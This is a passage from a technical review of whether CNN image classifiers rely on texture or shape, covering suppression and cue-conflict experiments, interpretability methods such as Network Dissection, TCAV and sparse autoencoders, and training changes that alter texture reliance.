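For shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly without cutting it. For texture, they used Gaussian blur. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracies at similar SDI values. All five CNNs, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

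Blur and warping are matched in strength only if the SDI measures both accurately, and it may be biased in two ways. It is computed on pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, while the networks receive them at 224 by 224, so it misses the loss of the finest detail and may understate the damage from blur. Its features also depend on position, so moving a dog's ear by a few pixels can raise the SDI even if the ear is still recognisable. If the SDI overstates the damage from warping in this way, a warp with the same SDI as a given blur is the milder change, and a network should do better on it. Both biases would make CNNs look more reliant on texture. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but applying a different measure to the same features would not remove either bias.

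Blur, too, removes shape as well as texture, leaving only 0.66 of the shape by Burgert and colleagues' scores. Jiang and colleagues provide good evidence that the earlier ranking depends on the choice and strength of the transformations, but weaker evidence that the true ranking is the reverse. They limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks, images and features they used.

### Cue decomposition

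In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each photograph, one that keeps mainly shape and one that keeps mainly texture.

The shape version comes from edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly at all across them. After 16,384 small steps, surfaces are almost flat and the main outlines remain. The texture version divides the image into irregular cells (a Voronoi diagram) by assigning each pixel to the nearest of 32 random points. Each cell is then filled with a piece of the same photograph taken from a random position.

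A ResNet-50 classified 99% of the intact photographs correctly, but only 24% of the shape versions and 84% of the texture versions. The next table lists these results with the others, as shares of the accuracy on intact images.

| Study and network | Texture removed by | Accuracy kept | Shape removed by | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues, standard ResNet-50 | bilateral filter | 80% | 6 by 6 shuffle | 28% |
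| Burgert and colleagues, modern ResNet-50 | bilateral filter | 87% | 6 by 6 shuffle | 62% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 (one typical setting) | Gaussian blur | 64% | grid distortion | 72% |
| Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-50 | edge-enhancing diffusion | 25% | irregular cells | 85% |

The strength of the smoothing probably explains most of the difference in the texture results. The shape results need another explanation, since the average cell with 32 cells is about 40 pixels across, close to the 37-pixel squares of the 6 by 6 grid. Training may partly explain them. Heinert and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from the same software library as Burgert and colleagues' modern version, and modern training often erases or swaps rectangular pieces of images. Burgert and colleagues warn that such training may prepare a network for shuffled images.

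Even the angle of the cuts affects accuracy. The same ResNet-50 classified 76% of images correctly when Heinert and colleagues cut them into an 8 by 8 grid of squares and shuffled the pieces, but only 7% when they turned the grid by 45 degrees and kept the pieces about the same size. Both versions contain much the same texture, so accuracy on shuffled images also measures how robust a network is to a particular kind of cut.

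Heinert and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a shape-bias score. If $Q_S$ is a network's accuracy on the shape versions, $Q_T$ its accuracy on the texture versions, and $s$ and $t$ the averages of these accuracies over 43 networks, then

$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

The published results imply that $s$ is about 0.57 and $t$ about 0.85. For ResNet-50, the two terms are $0.243/0.57 \approx 0.43$ and $0.843/0.85 \approx 0.99$, which gives a score of 0.30. Heinert and colleagues describe a score above 0.5 as a shape bias, but 0.5 only marks the typical balance among these 43 networks. For example, a large ConvNeXt scores 0.56 even though it did better on the texture versions (97%) than on the shape versions (84%).

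The score ranks networks much as the cue-conflict images do, with a rank correlation of 0.905. This supports the cue-conflict benchmark less than it appears to, because Heinert and colleagues compared several ways of extracting texture and chose the irregular cells partly based on that correlation. The correlation was only 0.27 with square shuffling and −0.30 with the tilted grid.

### Local detail as texture or as shape

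Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call the local detail that networks use. BagNet, which scores small patches separately and averages the results, illustrates this. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of about 80%. Brendel and Bethge found that, besides the beaks and fingers, it relied mainly on cover text to recognise book jackets and on the place where the suit meets the neck to recognise grooms.

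Burgert and colleagues count a beak or a collar as local shape, and they suggest that the cue-conflict experiment may have revealed reliance on local shape rather than a texture bias. The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles imply, because both descriptions fit a network that depends on details a few dozen pixels wide and makes less use of how those details are arranged.

The 6 by 6 shuffle cannot show which of the two names fits, because it would disrupt a purely local network too. BagNet's largest patches are 33 pixels wide, and each shuffled square is 37 pixels wide. A patch fits inside a square in only $5 \times 5 = 25$ positions, while the square has $37 \times 37 = 1{,}369$ pixels. So after the shuffle, only about 2% of patches would lie within one square, and the rest would cross a boundary between squares. The share within one square is about 32% for 17-pixel patches and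 about 61% for 9-pixel patches.

A steep drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network was using anything larger than a 33-pixel patch, or that the patch contained a beak rather than a few cells of honeycomb. But it is evidence that the standard ResNet-50 needs more than very fine texture, such as single hairs, because most of that texture would survive.

Brendel and Bethge tested more directly whether other networks work like BagNet. They blanked out separate squares of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the separate effects on the class score should add up to the joint effect. For VGG-16, they nearly did when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts more, so the VGG-16 result should not be generalized to all CNNs.

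In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) changed an object's overall shape while keeping the local detail. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would do this for about one pair in 81.

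BagNet performed near chance, as expected. A supervised vision transformer and one trained to match pictures with text had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%), but the first got 24% of the pairs right and the second got 78%. Doshi and colleagues also found that training on images with altered textures raised the shape-bias score on cue-conflict images but did little or nothing to improve accuracy on the anagrams.

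The anagrams show whether a network can use the arrangement of parts, but not whether the local detail it uses is texture or local shape. To separate those, a researcher would have to change a beak's surface while keeping its outline, or the reverse.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also applied their method to 15 datasets: five of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so they adjusted the score for chance:

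$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

In a task with ten equally common classes, a drop from 90% to 50% gives $(0.5 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.5$.

Networks for everyday photographs lost the most performance when shape was suppressed. Those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture. This makes sense because farmland and housing look much like repeating patterns from above, while colour helps identify cells and skin conditions.

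Results varied around the average within each field. Smoothing the texture reduced performance moderately on blood cells and tissue slides but little on retinal or skin images. Removing colour made no difference to chest X-rays, which are already grey.

These comparisons are sounder than ranking shape against texture for a single network, since every dataset went through the same filter. They still aren't perfectly matched, because a filter of fixed width removes more from a picture whose important detail is fine, which may be the case for satellite images. The results also depend on training. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less from texture or colour suppression, and up to 7% more from shape suppression, than those trained from scratch.

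### When an average hides a class

A network can depend on dots to recognise some bibs even if smoothing texture hardly affects its overall accuracy. Suppose 10 of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of bibs show dots, and removing the dots makes the network misclassify 8 of them. Its accuracy would fall by 16 percentage points on bibs but by only 0.016 points on all 50,000 photographs. The 16 categories in the main suppression experiment do not include bibs.

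Burgert and colleagues found that reliance varied between classes. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 classes. Zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web depended unusually little on local shape, as one would expect if the network recognises them by patterns that survive shuffling. Bath towel, stingray and American alligator depended unusually strongly on texture. With only 50 photographs per class, an accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so some of the unusual classes may be due to chance. As with association rates, checking them on the other half of the photographs would help.

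Texture is likely to matter more when the classes are similar. Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, trained networks to treat a photograph and a jumble of its patches as different, which made them rely less on local detail. At one setting, accuracy at naming the dog breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, but accuracy at recognising the animal as a dog barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. The jumbled patches contain eyes and ears as well as fur, so the lost detail was not all texture. Still, the result suggests that a test with "dog" as a single category will miss much of a network's need for local detail.

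*Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) describes a way to test whether a network's reliance on texture to recognize one class depends on the other classes in the task. The researchers train networks to distinguish pigs from cats, dogs and lions, which also have hair, and then from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, which are mostly smooth. They weaken the pigs' texture in both tasks and compare how much performance drops. If hair is what separates a pig from a walrus, the drop should be larger in the second task. One classifier can therefore rely on texture to recognize a class that another classifier recognizes without it.

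A general-purpose filter is unsuitable for dots and bibs because it leaves bold dots visible. A researcher would need new photographs of dotted and plain bibs, perhaps 200 of each, and would paint out the dots without changing the folds, outline or background. Repainting the plain bibs in the same way would control for the effects of the editing. The following accuracies are made up to illustrate a possible result.

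| | Dotted bibs | Plain bibs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80% | 70% |
| Cloth repainted without dots | 62% | 68% |

Removing the dots and repainting the cloth lowers accuracy by 18 points, while repainting alone lowers it by 2, so the estimated effect of the dots is 16 points. Each photograph is compared with its own edited version, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers change. If the classifier's answers go from right to wrong on 42 of the 200 dotted bibs and from wrong to right on 6, the net loss is 18 points, give or take about 6.

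If the accuracy instead hardly changes, the researcher should look at how far the score for "bib" leads the score for the next class. If painting out the dots reduces this lead from 5 points to 3, the dots contribute to the classification, but the other cues are enough without them. Repeating the test with the neckline or the baby's face covered would show whether the network needs the dots when those cues are missing.

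## Finding texture concepts inside the network

An association table shows only which labels a network gives to texture images. When a ResNet-50 labels 38.1% of striped images "zebra", it may contain something that responds to stripes in general, or it may be responding to actual zebras in some of the images. Examining the network's activations, the outputs of the layers between the pixels and the class scores, can help distinguish these two explanations. It can also reveal textures that the network represents but that never determine its top label.

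### Matching single units to textures

A unit is one filter of a convolutional layer together with its responses across the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) labels each unit with the concept it matches best. It uses Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, colours and 47 textures from DTD.

They run every Broden image through the network and record how strongly the unit responds at each position. Next they find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarge its map of responses to the size of the image, and keep the regions above that level. They compare these regions with the labelled ones by intersection over union (IoU):

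$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ in which unit $k$ responds strongly and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. For textures, the sums cover only the texture images, and the label fills the whole image. A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose the striped images have a total area of 100, and a unit responds strongly over 6 of it and over another 4 in other texture images. Its IoU is $6/(100+4) \approx 0.058$, so it counts as a stripe detector even though it does not respond strongly to 94% of the striped area. The 0.5% rule is partly responsible. Striped images make up one forty-seventh of the total texture area, so a unit that responds to 0.5% of that area, all of it striped, has an IoU of only about 0.24.

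*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of texture units in each layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The shares here are fractions of the units that people could interpret.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Texture units | Texture share | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 19 | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 53 | 42% | 17% |
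| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64 | 26% | 44% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 72 | 28% | 49% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 23 | 12% | 59% |

Bau and colleagues saw the same general trend in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with colours and textures dominating the first two layers and more objects and parts in the fifth. The object units may still be responding to texture rather than shape, because a unit whose strongest responses fall on dogs counts as an object unit even if it is responding to fur.

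The automatic labels are also least reliable for texture units, the units most relevant to this topic. Depending on the layer, raters accepted 26% to 58% of these labels, compared with 68% to 96% of the labels written by people. For one unit in the fourth layer, people wrote "windows", while the automatic label was "chequered".

A network can also spread a texture over many units. Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information. After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a matching unit. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on the mixed units, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without mixing. So a network may still represent stripes even if no unit matches "striped".

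### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a texture in a whole layer at once. They record the layer's activations for a set of striped images and a set of random ones, then train a linear classifier to separate the two. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

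They then take photographs of zebras and calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. If $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ and $h_{l,k}$ for the calculation that turns them into the score of class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

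In a layer with two units, suppose the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and $v$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The sensitivity is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$, so a step of 0.01 raises the zebra score by about 0.01. The final result, called the TCAV score, is the share of the class's photographs $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$TCAV = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In TCAV, a tiny rise in a class's score counts as much as a large one. The formula also leaves out the scores of other classes. If a step towards stripes raises the tiger score more than the zebra score, the probability of "zebra" can fall even when zebra's TCAV score for stripes is 1.

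Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random, and a meaningless vector can get a high score by chance. This risk is greatest near the output. After the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50, only averaging and a linear layer remain, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1 (barring a sensitivity of zero). To guard against chance results, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images. They then test whether the average score differs from 0.5, using a two-sided t-test with a correction for testing two hypotheses.

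With 500 runs, a small effect can pass. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then

$$t = \frac{0.53 - 0.5}{0.2/\sqrt{500}} \approx 3.4$$

which is clearly significant. The test shows that the result does not depend on the choice of random images, but it cannot reveal a fault in the striped ones.

In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), "dotted" got a high score for zebras in one middle layer but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to compute the vectors and also reports that "striped" influences the zebra class, with both the new method and the older one.

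The striped images are a weak point here too. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues took some of their concept images from Broden, so the striped ones probably came from DTD and may have included zebras. If so, a vector trained on them would point partly towards zebras, which could well raise the zebra score. Images of striped cloth and wallpaper would make a fairer set.

Noise can also mislead the method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a warning by Pahde and colleagues that a classifier's weights may align poorly with the concept. Suppose stripes raise unit A but not unit B, while random changes in brightness affect both equally. The best classifier subtracts B from A to cancel the brightness, so its weight vector points along $(1, -1)$. If the zebra score doesn't depend on A and falls when B rises, a step along this vector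 raises the score, even though stripes don't affect it. Pahde and colleagues propose using a pattern vector instead, which follows how the activations differ between the two sets. In this example it would point along A alone, so a step along it would correctly leave the score unchanged.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested their concept scores on a problem where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong to varying degrees, then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on them. For cabs and cucumbers, the concept scores closely matched the results. In a separate test, 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time. This is good evidence that concept vectors can reflect what a network uses, though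 captions are much easier to separate from objects than textures such as a zebra's stripes.

### Shape and texture, layer by layer

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each layer is devoted to either cue. They applied five DTD textures to every photograph in a set of object pictures by style transfer. Two versions of the same photograph share a shape, and two different photographs with the same style share a texture. A neuron that encodes texture should respond similarly to both members of a texture pair, so for each neuron $i$ they computed the correlation between its responses to the two members over many pairs:

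$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} a_{ip}\,b_{ip}$$

where $a_{ip}$ and $b_{ip}$ are the neuron's responses to the two pictures in pair $p$, each rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the $n$ pairs.

They summed the correlations for each cue, then used softmax to convert the two totals and a baseline for everything else into shares of the layer.

In a second experiment, they froze the network and trained a small read-out on each layer to trace objects in ordinary photographs, either by outlining them or by labeling every pixel with a class. The read-out scores are average IoU, from 0 to 100, for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

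| Stage | Shape share | Texture share | Outlines | Outlines with class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

Training on Stylized-ImageNet instead changed the last stage to 26.2% shape and 23.3% texture but left the first three almost unchanged.

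The shares are better for comparing networks than for counting neurons. Softmax gives every cue a positive share, even one that no neuron encodes, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline. They count 692 texture neurons among the 2,048 in the last stage, while Network Dissection gives 499, including units for colours and materials. Style transfer also applies texture to the background, which probably favours texture here as it does in cue-conflict images.

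*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* grouped the DTD images by their Gram matrices, the tables of feature correlations used in style transfer, in five layers of each of 12 CNNs. The match with DTD's 47 classes mostly improved with depth, up to about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because a deep layer can have fewer neurons that track texture and still sort textures more as people do. Some of the improvement may also come from objects, since a deep layer could group striped images because they show zebras.

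The read-out scores show that the last stages contain a lot of information about where objects are. An untrained ResNet-50 scored only 48.0 for outlines. But a read-out could find a dog by telling fur from grass, even if the network didn't represent the dog's shape. The ImageNet-trained network's score fell to 45.7 on pictures with replaced textures, which fits that explanation, although those pictures were also unlike the ones used to train the read-out.

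Even a perfect read-out would not show that the classifier uses the information, because the read-out has its own weights. Suppose the last layer has one unit for stripes and another for a horse-like outline, and the zebra score is three times the stripe unit plus zero times the outline unit. A new read-out can recover the outline exactly, but changing the outline unit's value has no effect on the zebra score. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that the layers may still encode shape when a prediction on a cue-conflict image follows texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* summarises earlier research that places the preference for texture mainly in the final decision step.

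This also explains how texture can have twice the share of shape in the last stage even though Burgert and colleagues find that the network loses more accuracy when they disrupt local shape. The loss of accuracy shows how much the classification depends on a feature, which can differ from that feature's share of what the layer contains.

Islam and colleagues came closer to testing whether the network uses these cues by removing neurons. Removing the 300 neurons most specific to texture lowered the score for outlines with class names from 50.9 to 37.6. The score fell to 38.0 when they removed the 300 most specific to shape, and to 40.0 when they removed 300 of the others. These differences are too small to single out either cue, and the scores are for the read-out rather than the network's own ImageNet labels.

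### Sparse autoencoders

A concept vector requires the researcher to suspect stripes in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which Choi and Lim applied to CLIP to search datasets for hidden cues, can instead suggest features of the classifier itself. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the activations $x$ at one position in the image as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

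where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(x)$, which is usually zero, is how active that feature is.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found features for colours, animal poses and body parts in the network's middle layers. One feature responds to dogs with fluffy white fur and receives input from a feature for animal faces in the previous layer. These are selected examples, and the fur feature may respond to the dog as much as to the fur.

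Representing a texture may also take more than one direction. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped directions into blocks and found that InceptionV1's well-known curve detectors all read from one continuous curve concept. In a test with artificial data, an ordinary sparse autoencoder split such concepts into fragments and recovered about 53% of their variation, while the block methods recovered 93% to 97%. Stripes vary continuously in angle and width, so an ordinary autoencoder could well split them into many features, each only weakly linked to "zebra".

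Researchers have also begun to test these features on DTD. For each of the 47 textures, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) chooses one or five features using 50 training images per class, then measures how well they pick out that texture. This tests whether a vision model represents textures, but doesn't show whether a classifier uses them.

Switching a feature off tests whether the network uses it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this in a ConvNeXt. The researchers encode the activations of the last stage, set one feature to zero, decode the result and run the rest of the network on it. They zero the feature either at the position where it is strongest or at all 49 positions. For comparison, they switch off a random feature. They also encode and decode the activations without changing anything, because the autoencoder's errors can alter the prediction too.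 *SALVE* (2025) ranks the features of a ResNet-18 by their average activation in each class, then edits the network's weights to control those features.

This recent work on CNNs deals mainly with curves, animals and aircraft. It provides tools for measuring how much a stripe feature contributes to "zebra", but does not yet include that measurement.

### Stripes and zebras

For stripes and zebras, a positive result from each method would mean something different.

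| Method | Positive result | What it says about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Association rate | The network labels many striped images "zebra" | Something in these images produces the label, but it may be a zebra |
| Unit match | A unit's strongest responses fall on striped images | Nothing about the zebra score |
| Concept vector | A small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in most zebra photographs | The later layers respond to that direction, which may or may not stand for stripes |
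| Switching off a feature | The zebra score falls more than with a random feature | The score for these photographs depends on the feature |

All but the last have at least some published support. The association rates come from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the concept-vector result comes from GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. The only evidence for the unit match is that networks of this kind have texture units. Because the results come from different networks, they do not show that all of these findings hold in any one network. The three methods also probably share many of the same striped photographs, so zebras in those pictures could produce a positive result with all three.

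Disagreement between the methods can be more informative than agreement. Suppose a network has a high association rate for stripes and zebras, but its concept vector for stripes fails the significance test. If the rate drops once the researcher removes pictures of zebras, the original rate was misleading. If it stays high, the vector may come from the wrong layer. Another possibility is that real zebras already have enough stripes that adding slightly more, which is the effect the vector measures, no longer raises the zebra score.

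Conversely, a concept vector can show an effect that doesn't appear in the table of associations. With the generated PTD images, stripes and zebras are not among ResNet-50's strongest pairs. If a concept vector for the same network still showed a clear effect, stripes might raise the zebra score, but not enough to make it the top label. For example, stripes could lift "zebra" from 2 points to 5 while "radiator" gets 6. The table would show no association, but the same 3 points could decide the label of a photograph that also shows a mane and hooves.

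If the network has a stripe unit but stripes show neither an association with a class nor a concept-vector effect on it, that would suggest that the network represents stripes but uses them for other classes. If there is an association but no stripe unit, the texture could be spread over many units.

A researcher has to intervene on the network's activations to settle whether it uses stripes to recognise zebras. Suppose that, across a set of zebra photographs, "zebra" leads the next class by 8 points on average. Encoding and decoding the activations reduces the lead to 7, switching off a random feature of similar strength reduces it to 6.8, and switching off the stripe feature reduces it to 3. Switching off the stripe feature therefore lowers the lead by about 3.8 points more than switching off the random one. All the zebras might still get the right label, which would mean that the network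 uses stripes but can recognise these zebras without them.

The feature must also represent stripes rather than zebras as a whole. The researcher can check this by testing whether it activates on striped shirts but not on zebras with the stripes painted out. The researcher can also run the repainted photographs through the unaltered network, which is a test that does not depend on the autoencoder. If repainting lowers the zebra score but switching off the feature does not, the autoencoder has probably split stripes into several features or missed some of them. If switching off the feature has the larger effect, the feature probably represents more than stripes.

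## Deciding whether an association is harmful and reducing it

Hoak and colleagues contrast the association between paisley and aprons, which is a candidate for correction, with the one between a waffled pattern and waffles, which is not. They note that no one has comprehensively studied when a classifier should learn a texture. They want future fixes to target the particular cases where texture does harm, but they do not test any such fixes.

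### When an association does harm

Whether a texture belongs to a class depends partly on the other classes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, point out that lemons and oranges are hard to tell apart without texture. They trained one network to follow shape and another to follow texture, and the two did well on different classes. The shape network was good at obelisks but poor at fur coats, while the texture network was good at brain coral but poor at trolleybuses, whose sides carry varied advertisements. A rough test is to imagine the object with another surface and ask whether it would still clearly belong to its class. A paisley apron would if it were dyed plain blue, but a lemon with the peel of an orange would not.

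A texture that belongs to the class can still fail where the model is used, for example if dried mud covers an elephant's skin. An accidental texture can also work well for a while. If all of a shop's bibs are dotted and none of its other cloth is, dots identify the bibs perfectly until the stock changes.

An association between a texture and a class can lead a classifier to mistake other objects with the texture for that class, or to miss members of the class that lack the texture. Suppose dots appear on 20% of bibs and 5% of shower curtains. If a classifier uses this fact optimally, dots multiply the odds of "bib" against "shower curtain" by $0.20/0.05 = 4$, while a lack of dots multiplies them by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$. Dots therefore raise the chance of mistaking a dotted curtain for a bib much more than their absence raises the chance of missing a plain bib, so testing only plain bibs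 could miss most of the harm.

Average accuracy also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. If a marketplace fails to list some plain bibs, a seller who offers only plain bibs may lose many sales, while one who also offers other bibs loses a few. The same error rate would matter more in a system that searches for bibs recalled for safety reasons.

Agreement with human vision is a poor test of whether an association is harmful. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) warn that people who expect a classifier to see as they do may misjudge when it will fail. But they add that human visual judgements have their own biases, which models should not copy.

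### How training encourages texture use

Standard CNN architectures can learn shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shapes and textures conflicted, once with shape labels and once with texture labels. One set had large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so the two tasks have the same 26 possible answers and the same best possible accuracy. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letters than the small ones.

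The researchers therefore looked for the cause in the way networks train on ImageNet. In standard training, the network is given a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A crop from an elephant's side contains skin but no outline, yet it is still labelled "elephant". When the researchers used the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias on cue-conflict images rose by 5 to 9 percentage points in all four networks they tested. They then altered the appearance of half the training images at random. These are the results for ResNet-50.

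| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (standard) | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | 28.4% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 70.7% |
| Random crops, colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Random crops, blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Random crops, noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
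| The same, with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, applied more often and for three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

In the last row, shape answers are more than three times as common as with standard training. The network got better at using the shapes in these images, so the higher score does not come only from a loss of texture. Accuracy also rose on hand-drawn sketches, from 22.4% to 30.5%, but fell by 5.5 points on ordinary photographs. Colour distortion had a smaller effect on shape bias and did not reduce accuracy. The paper gives the same three cue-conflict figures for noise alone as for colour distortion combined with blur, so one set may be a copying error.

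The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But supervised training with SimCLR's image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for most of the difference. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer criticized this comparison because the researchers trained the final classifier of each self-supervised network with standard crops and flips, which could have brought back some of the texture bias.

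Architecture also had a modest effect. Replacing convolutions with local attention, which weighs nearby positions by their content, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, so this design did not reliably increase shape bias.

Networks that favour texture still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and it identified the shape in 66.2% of conflict images and the texture in 80.9%. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used stylised images to retrain only the scale and offset parameters of a network's normalisation layers. The number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network apparently already had useful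 shape features but gave them little weight, so it may sometimes be possible to reduce texture reliance without retraining the whole network.

### Changing the training images

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to make texture useless as a cue. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The method, called AdaIN, takes a CNN's responses $X$ to the photograph, filter by filter, and replaces their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ with the painting's values $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$:

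$$\hat{X} = \hat\sigma\,\frac{X - \mu}{\sigma} + \hat\mu$$

It then turns the new responses back into a picture. For example, if a filter responds with 1 and 3 at two positions, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the same filter's responses to the painting have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the original responses become 3 and 7. The second position still has the stronger response, which is why the picture keeps its layout while its surface changes.

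Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones gave an accuracy of 76.7%. The gain of 0.6 points over the original 76.1% might come from the extra training, although Li and colleagues found that doubling the training time of an ordinary ResNet-50 made no difference. Another concern, for bibs, is that a method that preserves layout may also preserve bold dots.

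Li and colleagues kept texture useful by combining two training photographs and giving the result both labels. If $y_s$ is the label of the photograph that supplies the shape and $y_t$ the label of the one that supplies the texture, the new label is

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\,y_s + (1 - \gamma)\,y_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, an image of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon is labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trained on both these images and ordinary ones, with separate normalisation layers for each kind. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9%, and the larger ResNet-152's rose from 78.6% to 79.8%. Ordinary training for twice as long brought ResNet-152 to 79.1%, so perhaps 0.7 points of its gain came from the method itself.

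The comparison of labels is the strongest part of this study. ResNet-50 trained with shape labels alone on the same kind of images scored 76.2%, slightly below the ordinary network. The network trained with both labels also did better than the ordinary one on sketches (28.4% against 23.8%) and on photographs of materials (75.8% against 74.6%), so its better use of shape did not make it worse at using texture.

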